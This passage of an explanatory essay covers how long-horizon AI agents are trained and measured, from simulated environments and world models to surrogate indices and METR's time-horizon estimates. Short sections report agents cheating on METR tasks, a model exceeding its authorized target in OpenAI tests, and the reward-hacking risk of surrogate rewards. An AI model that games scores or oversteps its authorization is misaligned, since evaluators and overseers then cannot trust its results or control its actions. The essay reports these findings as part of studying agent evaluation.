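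This simulator's rules couldn't be wrong, because it was the game itself with a few items and most of the characters removed. Only the opponents were artificial. They were the agent's current version in 80 per cent of training games and older versions in the rest. The agent still won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, including 3,140 that the human players abandoned, though 29 teams found ways to beat it.

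Training an agent against copies of itself can work well in a game with two opposing sides because a strategy that holds up against the strongest possible opponent will do at least as well against a weaker one. That guarantee doesn't extend to an agent running a shop, because customers aren't trying to defeat it and a pricing policy that works on one kind of customer can fail completely on another.

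### Making sure the hard part is still there

Developers have to build simulations of ordinary work themselves, and building them by hand is slow. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes TerminalHorizon, a system that builds them automatically. It produced 1,535 environments in 25 professional fields, including chip design and astronomy, for agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal.

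One agent chooses a kind of professional work that the collection lacks, and another uses documentation, code and fault reports to research how people do it. A third writes the instructions, the starting files, a sample solution and a hidden test. An environment built this way can easily give away too much of the solution. In the paper's example, a task that looks long and difficult asks the agent to write a core function, but the starting files already contain it, so the agent only has to change one number.

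To catch such cases, the system gives the task to an agent that had no part in building it and can't see the solution or the test. It then compares what this agent did with the work the task was supposed to require. If the agent skipped something because the environment had already supplied it, the system rebuilds the environment and tries again. The agent may still skip work by finding an efficient solution. The system then extends accepted tasks with new requirements that depend on earlier results and that the old solution doesn't satisfy.

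The researchers had a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempt each task twice and kept 2,852 of the runs. These averaged 52.8 turns, compared with 4 to 16 for tasks from nine other collections. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, to imitate the runs.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (terminal work) | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| AutomationBench (business automation) | 5.5% | 17.2% |
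| VitaBench (service tasks) | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench, retail (customer service) | 84.9% | 87.5% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 86.7% | 93.3% |

The gain in mathematics is only two problems out of 30, but the gains on the business and service tasks are substantial. These gains don't show that task length was responsible, because the study didn't train a comparison group on short versions of the same tasks, and the other collections differ from this one in much more than length.

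The teacher also failed often, passing 50 per cent of a sample of 100 tasks. If that rate is typical, about 1,500 of its 3,070 runs succeeded, so more than 1,300 of the 2,852 runs used for training failed. The model improved anyway, perhaps because a run can include sensible investigation and testing even if the final product misses a requirement.

Imitating more of a long run doesn't always help. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) cut a teacher's runs off at different lengths. Agents trained on the first 12,000 tokens solved 29 tasks on Terminal-Bench, while those trained on the first 16,000 solved 26. Agents trained on very short extracts stopped too early, and those trained on long ones persisted too long. Training on short extracts first, and then only on the continuations to which the model already assigned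 the highest probability, worked better than using all the long runs.

Simulated environments also let an agent learn from its own attempts. *T1* (2026) reports that a model solved 20.0 per cent of a hard set of terminal tasks at first, 28.3 per cent after imitation and 38.0 per cent after reinforcement learning. Terminal work suits this approach because the simulated terminal is a real computer, so commands have the same effect there as elsewhere.

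### Practising inside a learned world model

If nobody can write down the rules of an environment, an agent may be able to learn them from recordings and then practise inside its own predictions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that was trained this way. Its task was to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing and never played the real game during training.

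The model first learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to predict which actions people took and which of them earned a reward. Finally, it generated continuations of recorded scenes, chose the actions in them itself, and used reinforcement learning to improve those choices.

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 one-hour test games and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29 per cent. An agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated the recordings made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. Simulated practice helped more at later milestones, where good examples are rarer.

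This is weaker evidence of long-horizon planning than the 24,000 actions suggest. The researchers divided the task into stages, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, and told the agent which to attempt next, so it learned to carry out each stage of a plan that people had written. With a discount factor of 0.997 and 20 actions a second, the agent's own horizon was about 17 seconds. The world model's memory also covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so a chest the agent filled a minute ago may hold something else when the agent returns.

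Only some of the recordings needed to include the players' actions. When the model was trained with actions for just 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions at least 85 per cent as well, on two measures of image quality, as when it had actions for every hour. This would be useful in business, where records of what happened to a firm are much more common than records of what its owner decided.

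The choice of recordings can make a world model too optimistic. Hafner and colleagues trained the policy on clips in which players achieved something, but kept those clips from dominating the world model's training. Otherwise, the world model would have learned that attempts usually succeed. Similarly, a world model trained on the histories of surviving shops would predict that when a shop moves, customers find the new site in time, because they did for almost every surviving shop that moved.

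### Small errors over long plans

An agent that plans with a world model feeds each prediction back in to get the next one. If every prediction adds an error e, and the model multiplies any existing error by a at each step, the error after n steps is

e(aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1)

or simply ne when a is 1. With e at 0.1 per cent, the result depends almost entirely on a.

| Growth of existing errors per step | Error after 40 steps | Error after 80 steps |
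|---|---|---|
| Shrink by 10% (a = 0.9) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Unchanged (a = 1) | 4% | 8% |
| Grow by 5% (a = 1.05) | 12% | 97% |

In the shop, a wrong guess about Monday's milk sales hardly affects the forecast for a Monday in June, but a wrong guess about how quickly new customers bring their friends causes an error that grows every month.

The same multiplication makes it hard to search for a good plan. A common method computes how a small change to each action would change the final predicted state, and adjusts the actions accordingly. For the first action in an 80-step plan, this effect is a product of about 80 factors. The product is about 2,000 if each factor is 1.1, and about 0.0002 if each is 0.9. The planner therefore changes the early actions wildly or hardly at all.

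*Gradient-based planning for world models at longer horizons* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and two others. Long plans more often require a temporary move away from the goal, such as going around a wall, so a planner that always heads for the goal gets stuck. The planner can also enter states not covered in the model's training, where the model's predictions are unreliable and may wrongly show the goal within reach.

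Their own planner, GRASP, starts with a guess at every intermediate state as well as every action. It then reduces the mismatches

Σₜ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

where F(sₜ, aₜ) is the state that the model predicts after action aₜ in state sₜ. Each term involves only one step, so no long product arises and the computer can work on all the steps at once. GRASP adds random noise to the guessed states to escape from dead ends. It also ignores the model's advice about how to change a state to make the next prediction come out right, because that advice tends to exploit the model's mistakes. The table shows success at Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place.

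| Steps in the plan | Sampling many plans | Ordinary gradient method | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

GRASP did better than the others on the longer plans, but its success rate still fell by more than four-fifths when the plan doubled in length. The experiment doesn't separate errors in the model's predictions from failures of the search, so the error formula above covers only one possible cause of the decline.

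Giving the planner more accurate predictions requires data from the states its plans reach. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) notes that developers train world models to predict the next state but then use them to choose among long plans. One of its remedies is to collect more data from a simulator, but according to the paper, a simulator isn't available for realistic tasks.

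An agent can also limit the damage by planning again after each real observation. This works for stock orders, since the agent can replace June's predicted sales with the real ones when June comes. But it has to rely on the whole year's predictions when it signs the lease.

### When the simulated customers are wrong

In the earlier example, the shop made $48,000 a year at the old site. At the new site it made $1,000 a month until customers found it and $9,000 a month afterwards. If customers take n months to find it, the first year's profit at the new site is

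108,000 − 8,000n

dollars. Moving is therefore better if n is 7 or less, and worse if it is 8 or more. A simulator that sets n at 6 predicts $60,000 from moving. If n is really 9, the true figure is $36,000. An agent could practise for a million simulated years and become more and more certain of the wrong decision.

Developers often vary uncertain features of a simulation during training, as OpenAI did with the characters and equipment in Dota 2. This makes an agent less dependent on any single value, but developers still have to choose the range. If n is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 9 months, the average profit from moving is $60,000 and the agent learns to sign. If the range is 4 to 12, the average is $44,000 and it learns to refuse. Variation is more useful when the agent can find out the actual value. It might then learn to ask neighbouring shops how long their customers took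 to arrive, or to pay for a break clause.

Simulated rivals pose a harder problem, because training rewards the agent for finding their weaknesses. If the simulated rival never responds to a price cut, the agent will learn to cut prices, and a real rival may start a price war. Using language models to play customers and rivals makes their replies more realistic, but a simulated customer that writes plausible emails won't necessarily buy as much as a real one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* showed that models can become much better at predicting an environment's next response, but whether the lease pays off depends on how thousands of people respond over many months.

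The most direct test of a business simulation would be to take several agents that rank differently in it and have each run several real shops. If they ranked similarly in the real shops, practice in the simulation would probably be useful; if not, high scores would mostly reflect the simulation's quirks. Andon Market can't provide this test because it is one shop run by one agent, and TerminalHorizon's gains came from benchmarks rather than businesses. A less expensive first step would be to replay past decisions in the simulator and check whether it reproduces what happened, though a simulator that passes this check may still predict the effects of an untried policy incorrectly.

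### Estimating the long-run effect from early signs

Economists face a similar delay when they want to know how a programme affects people's earnings ten years later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed combining several short-run results into one prediction of the long-run result. The method uses two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that is too recent to have long-run results. The other consists of older records that contain both short-run and long-run results but no experiment. The *surrogate index* is

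μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

the average long-run result Y in the older records among cases with short-run results s and background characteristics x. The estimated effect of the programme is its effect on this index.

In the simplest case, the calculation is a weighted sum. Suppose a chain chooses 100 of its 200 branches at random and moves them to better sites. After three months, the moved branches have 150 more visitors a week than the others, but the share of customers who come back is 5 percentage points lower. In older records, each additional 100 weekly visitors went with $6,000 more profit over the following three years, and each additional 10 points of returning customers went with $4,000 more. The estimated effect of moving is

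1.5 × 6,000 − 0.5 × 4,000 = $7,000

per branch, nearly three years before the real figure is available.

This estimate assumes that the chain chose the branches at random, or at least in a way that it can correct for. It also assumes *comparability*, meaning that the older records show the same relation between early and late results as the new branches will. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the example of judging job training in Guatemala with employment records from Mexico, where the relation may differ.

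The third assumption, *surrogacy*, is the most demanding. Once the short-run results are known, knowing whether a branch moved must reveal nothing more about its long-run profit. If moving also adds $12,000 in rent over the three years, and the index leaves rent out, the true effect is a loss of $5,000. The chain knows the rent and can easily include it, but it can't include a new competitor that the better site will attract in the second year. The revised version, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), points out that such a violation can't be detected from the two sets of data, since neither contains both the programme and the long-run result.

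The researchers tested the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. They set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them with an index based on employment in the first six quarters and records from three other sites. The prediction came close to the measured long-run effect, and its standard error (the usual measure of statistical uncertainty) was 35 per cent smaller. The uncertainty can shrink because the index leaves out whatever luck people had after the sixth quarter. But the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results for comparison. They hope others will build a library of indices that have passed such tests.

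*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* applied the method to nine long-running experiments in development economics. The method underestimated positive long-run effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes worked. Its standard errors were about half those from the real long-run results. Halving the standard error normally takes four times as many cases, so the method could help a lot where comparable decisions are few. The study didn't find that the bias was smaller when the index predicted long-run results more accurately, so an index that predicts well may still give a poor estimate of a programme's effect.

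Hidden causes can make a surrogate index wrong about the direction of an effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to an online service can increase short-run use but eventually lead more customers to leave. Loyal customers use a service a lot and also stay, so old records make heavy use look like a cause of staying. Frequent reminders that increase use will then score well, even if they drive customers away. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction that uses other measurements as stand-ins for the hidden cause, which helps only if such measurements exist. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) reports a clear violation of surrogacy in real data.

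Using the index as a reward for an agent is riskier than using it to evaluate a programme. The economists evaluated a single training programme, which was designed without reference to the index. Rewarding an agent with the index would encourage reward hacking. For example, the chain's agent could get 150 more visitors a week by giving away coffee.

An agent can also invent an indicator that misleads it. Zou and colleagues gave two agents 12 hours to combine several views of a scene into one three-dimensional model. The untrained agent invented a score that compared its result with a single view, did well on it and stopped after 12 minutes. The agent trained on TerminalHorizon's runs tested its result against views it had left out, found parts of the scene missing and kept working. Its hidden final score was 27 per cent higher. The researchers chose this single example, but it illustrates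 how an agent can stop too soon when its indicator covers only part of the goal.

### Training on questions that already have answers

Another way to avoid waiting is to train a model to forecast events that have already happened but that it doesn't know about. A developer collects questions such as "Will this chain close a branch before June?", gives the model only what was available in January, and scores its probability at once. A common score is the squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true probability is q, the average score is

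(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is smallest when the model reports the true probability. The second is luck, which no forecaster can remove, and it dominates when events are hard to predict. If q is 0.55, a forecaster who always says 55 per cent averages a score of 0.2475, and one who always says 50 per cent averages 0.25. It takes about 1,600 independent questions to make that difference twice its standard error. This is feasible with old questions, because a developer can score thousands in an afternoon.

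The answers have to stay hidden from the model, though, and they can leak in several ways. The model may have read about the event in pre-training. A search tool may return an article dated January that its publisher updated in June. Even the choice of questions can give the answer away. If a developer writes questions from news reports, and newspapers report closures more often than shops staying open, the model can score well by predicting closure every time. The model learns from leaks to look for traces of the answer, which is useless for questions about the real future. The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet, but then developers have to wait for the outcomes.

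A forecaster with no leaks can still give bad advice. In an invented example, 200 owners decided whether to lease a larger site, and those in growing neighbourhoods were more likely to sign.

| Neighbourhood | Profitable after signing | Profitable without signing |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Not growing | 7 of 20 (35%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 67 of 100 (67%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

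A model without data on whether a neighbourhood is growing will correctly forecast that 67 per cent of owners who sign make a profit, compared with 48 per cent of those who don't. But signing lowered the chance of a profit by 5 points both in growing neighbourhoods and in the others. The agent needs a forecast of what will happen if it signs, which may differ from what usually happens to owners who sign because its reasons for signing may be quite different from theirs.

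OpenAI Five learned to predict the winner of a game, and its developers used its predictions at the start of play to choose characters, comparing all 4.9 million possible line-ups. The predictions could safely guide this choice because the line-ups in training were random, unlike the choices in lease records. A line-up that won more often therefore did so because of its characters, not because better players had picked it.

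### Learning from agents at work

Patel's preferred remedy is for models to learn from their work for users, where the customers and rivals are real. Companies already learn from real use in a limited way, through experiments on websites and apps. Athey and colleagues quote a discussion among technology companies whose leading concern was that most experiments last two weeks or less, although the companies care about long-term effects. Companies learn mostly how to increase clicks and visits from such short experiments, and the surrogate index is one of the ways they estimate longer-term effects.

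Deployed agents could improve on human records by recording the probability with which they chose each action. Suppose the 200 decisions in the table had come from an agent that signed with a probability of 80 per cent in growing neighbourhoods and 20 per cent elsewhere. The trainer can then weight each case by 1 divided by the probability of the choice the agent made. The 60 profitable signings in growing neighbourhoods count as 60/0.8 = 75, and the 7 elsewhere count as 7/0.2 = 35. Together they make 110 out of 200, or 55 per cent. The same calculation for not signing gives 60 per cent, so the trainer recovers the true difference of 5 points without knowing which neighbourhoods were growing.

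But the agent has to leave part of each decision to chance. If it always signs in growing neighbourhoods, there is nothing to compare those cases with. If an owner overrules the agent because of something it didn't know, the recorded probability no longer describes how the decision was made.

Missing results cause a further bias. Suppose half of all shops make a profit, and 60 per cent of the others close or stop using the agent before December. Of every 100 shops, 50 profitable and 20 unprofitable ones remain, so the agent's success rate appears to be 71 per cent. A developer can avoid this only by following up the shops that left. The shops that chose to use an agent may also differ from those that didn't, so what the agent learns may not apply to the next shop that adopts it.

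The results would also come from a policy up to a year out of date. Weighting the cases by their relative probability under the new and old policies partly corrects for this, but the estimates become very noisy once the two policies differ much.

An agent can experiment with stock orders by trying an unfamiliar product for a week, but few owners would let it decide at random on a three-year lease. A chain with hundreds of branches might allow this at sites where the agent predicts almost no difference between moving and staying, since a random choice there would cost little on average. The chain would learn three years later whether that prediction was right.

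## How long are the tasks agents now complete, and do they show planning?

By May 2026, the strongest agent measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Early in 2025, the best agent could do the same for tasks that take about one hour. But a program can check these tasks, and agents can usually test their work as they go, so the results are evidence of sustained work more than of judgement about distant consequences. Agents do worse on work that is harder to check.

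### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each agent then attempts every task six times (about eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*). Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures, which amounts to

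odds of success = (h / t)ᵇ

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and b is about 0.6. The curve therefore predicts success on about 60 per cent of 6-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks and 40 per cent of 24-hour tasks.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't measure how many decisions in the task depend on earlier ones.

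### From one hour to at least sixteen

The first three rows of the table come from a data release by METR (2026). The next three come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 |
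| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Measured in 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unreliable |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because METR corrected an error in its fitting in March 2026. Its earlier figure for Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours. The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024.

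METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and few are left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those; the rest have estimated times. Cotra, who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised some of the old ones, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent.

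Cheating adds another uncertainty. METR looks for runs in which the agent got its score in an unintended way, and human reviewers decide how to rescore them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three values, depending on how it scored the cheating. As an invented example, suppose an agent passes 60 per cent of its runs on 16-hour tasks but cheats in a third of those passes. Its pass rate is 60 per cent if the cheating counts as success and 40 per cent if it counts as failure. If METR drops those runs, the agent passes half of the remaining runs. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.6, the horizon would be about 31, 8 or 16 hours, respectively.

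Newer models may cheat less. OpenAI tested what its models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This evidence is limited because OpenAI was testing its own models and measured only one kind of misconduct.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. One untested possibility is that more skilled people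 attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and could also change the doubling time.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for an AI as the logarithm of the time humans need increases, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This doesn't account for the growth in the table, which starts from a one-hour horizon.

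### Does each extra minute carry the same risk?

Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. This is the 0.99^H calculation with minutes in place of steps. The probability of success is then

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the 80% time horizon, where p is 0.8, is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, its 80% horizon should be about 5 hours 9 minutes. METR's figure is 3 hours 6 minutes, or 0.19 times 16 hours. Because 16 hours is a lower bound, the real ratio may be smaller still. Metavert's figures for other models point the same way.

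| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |

Agents fail more often on fairly short tasks than the model predicts from their results on long ones, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded six times in a row on only about one task in 64.

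Ord's model can still hold for each task separately. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. Its overall 50% horizon is then 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes. Both are close to the values measured for Opus 4.5.

Another possible explanation is that the risk of failure falls during a run, for example because an agent that has understood the problem is past the part where it is most likely to fail. Errors in the human completion times would also flatten the curve, since some tasks listed as long would really be short.

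If long plans were especially difficult for agents, the risk of failure per minute should rise as tasks get longer. Success would then drop steeply after a certain length, and the 80% horizon would be more than 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's results show no such drop, although differences between tasks could hide one.

The two curves give very different estimates of the longest tasks an agent can complete with 99% reliability. For Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while the logistic curve gives about 19 seconds. METR reports neither estimate, because measuring such high reliability would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

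### Long work with quick feedback

METR's tasks require more than completing a series of short jobs. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that an agent can understand only if it knows what has already failed. To finish, it has to remember what it has tried and revise its plan.

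An agent working on METR's tasks can often find out within minutes whether a repair worked. The tasks are also self-contained and well specified, and a program scores the result. The shop's agent gets no comparable feedback after it signs the lease. An agent could have a 50% time horizon of several days on METR's tasks while making few decisions that it must wait a long time to test.

METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest evaluation in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes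 an MIT Technology Review article.

In one of these, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two judgments are compatible if the bar is lower than usefulness. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

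Designing an evaluation resembles the lease decision in that the designer has to anticipate how a test will work before anyone has used it. But METR's staff scored the designs before seeing how they turned out, so the result measures how far the models' judgement falls short of what experts want, and the experts could be wrong.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, another recent measurement, puts Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. It uses a different set of tasks, which Astra has nearly saturated. The researchers had earlier predicted that such horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra improved most clearly on tasks that need several sequential reasoning steps, so a model can now work through some of a problem internally before it writes anything. The estimate provides little evidence about plans that depend on events over many months.

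### Success on real research work

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete real research tasks inside the company without help. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. The last two rows of the table come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the results for these two ranges, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

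| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the data. Still, the pattern agrees with METR's. Under a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so the success rate should have fallen from 46% to 21%, but it fell only to 35%.

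The implied 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% one. This may explain why people draw opposite conclusions from the same data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam focuses on the 80% horizon. He estimates that it is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied.

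Agents may be slow to reach high reliability because they fail some tasks regardless of length. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible to complete as written, an agent has to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam's allowance for such requests therefore matters, and he acknowledges that it is uncertain.

Naam also says that predictions of METR's 80% horizon, extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, are 33 times as long as the 16-minute horizon at OpenAI. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which he puts at 4 hours, is only 15 times as long, though OpenAI's agents run on other models. Some of that gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take METR's testers more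 than two hours.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Feedback comes later when planning an experiment than when monitoring one, because the result arrives only after the money is spent.

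### Tests closer to running a business

Vending-Bench comes closer to the shop, since the agent has to keep a small business going for months. The agent starts with $500 and is scored on what the business is worth at the end. In the original 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, while the only person who tried it finished with $844 after five hours. But Claude's worst run ended with less than $500, after the confusion about deliveries led it to close the business. Failures didn't generally coincide with the model's context filling up, so a larger context alone would not have prevented them.

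Even in the year-long Vending-Bench 2, an agent can finish with a high balance by making many sensible short-term decisions, such as setting prices and ordering stock. That balance is therefore weak evidence of long-run judgement.

A designer could test long-run judgement by adding an early choice that the agent can't reverse, such as whether to sign the lease. After the agent chose, the simulator would run the year from that point many times with the lease and many times without it, using the same agent. Suppose signing led to an average profit of $60,000 and refusing to $48,000. The agent would then get credit only if it had signed, however much or little its own run earned. Running the test on many different shops would show whether the agent chose well more often than a simple rule such as "always sign". Any errors in the simulator would still affect the results.

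DeepPlanning, a benchmark from 2026, tests another part of planning. Agents arrange trips of several days or buy several products within limits on time and money, so an expensive hotel on the first night can make the rest of the trip unaffordable. The choices constrain one another, as they do in the shop. But a checker can judge the itinerary as soon as the agent has written it, and hotel prices don't rise in response to the agent's choices.

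OSWorld 2.0 tests agents that operate ordinary computer programs. At its release in June 2026, the full completion rate was 20.6 per cent. A task counts as complete only if every part of it is right, so this rate is hard to compare with scores that give partial credit. For example, if a task has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each of them 85 per cent of the time, it would average 85 per cent with partial credit but complete only about 20 per cent of such tasks. The agent might plan well but make mistakes in carrying out its plans, such as clicking the wrong button. A researcher would have to check whether the failed runs had a workable plan to find out.

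### Uneven horizons across domains

Agents' time horizons differ widely between domains, which one might not expect if a single general ability limited how long agents could stay on course. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other areas, including self-driving and computer use. It found that horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. METR cautioned that much of the data was less robust than its own software results. On its current page, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

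Such gaps can occur even if planning ability is general. Suppose an agent plans equally well in two domains but makes an error in 1 per cent of steps when programming and 5 per cent when using a mouse. If any error is fatal, it completes half of 69-step programming tasks and half of mouse tasks with 13 or 14 steps. If a person needs a minute for each programming step and ten seconds for each mouse step, the agent's time horizons are 69 minutes and a little over 2 minutes. This 31-fold difference comes entirely from perception and human speed.

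Similar growth rates don't establish a general ability either. Each new model usually has more pre-training, better tools and more practice in several domains at once, so its horizons could rise together even if nothing learned in one domain helped in another. Surge AI's experiment is more informative because it trained a single model on office tasks and then measured that model's success on software tasks.

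The mix of tasks in each domain also makes the comparison harder. METR's software suite includes debugging jobs in which an agent can recover from most mistakes, while another domain's benchmark may consist of short tasks in which mistakes can't be undone. Even within software, changing the suite changed GPT-5's horizon by half. A fairer comparison would match tasks on the number of dependent decisions, the delay before feedback and whether mistakes can be undone, then time people with equal experience in each domain. Any large differences that remained would suggest that agents lack particular knowledge or skills. If horizons fell in every domain as the feedback delay grew, with the tasks otherwise unchanged, that would suggest a common weakness in planning for distant results.
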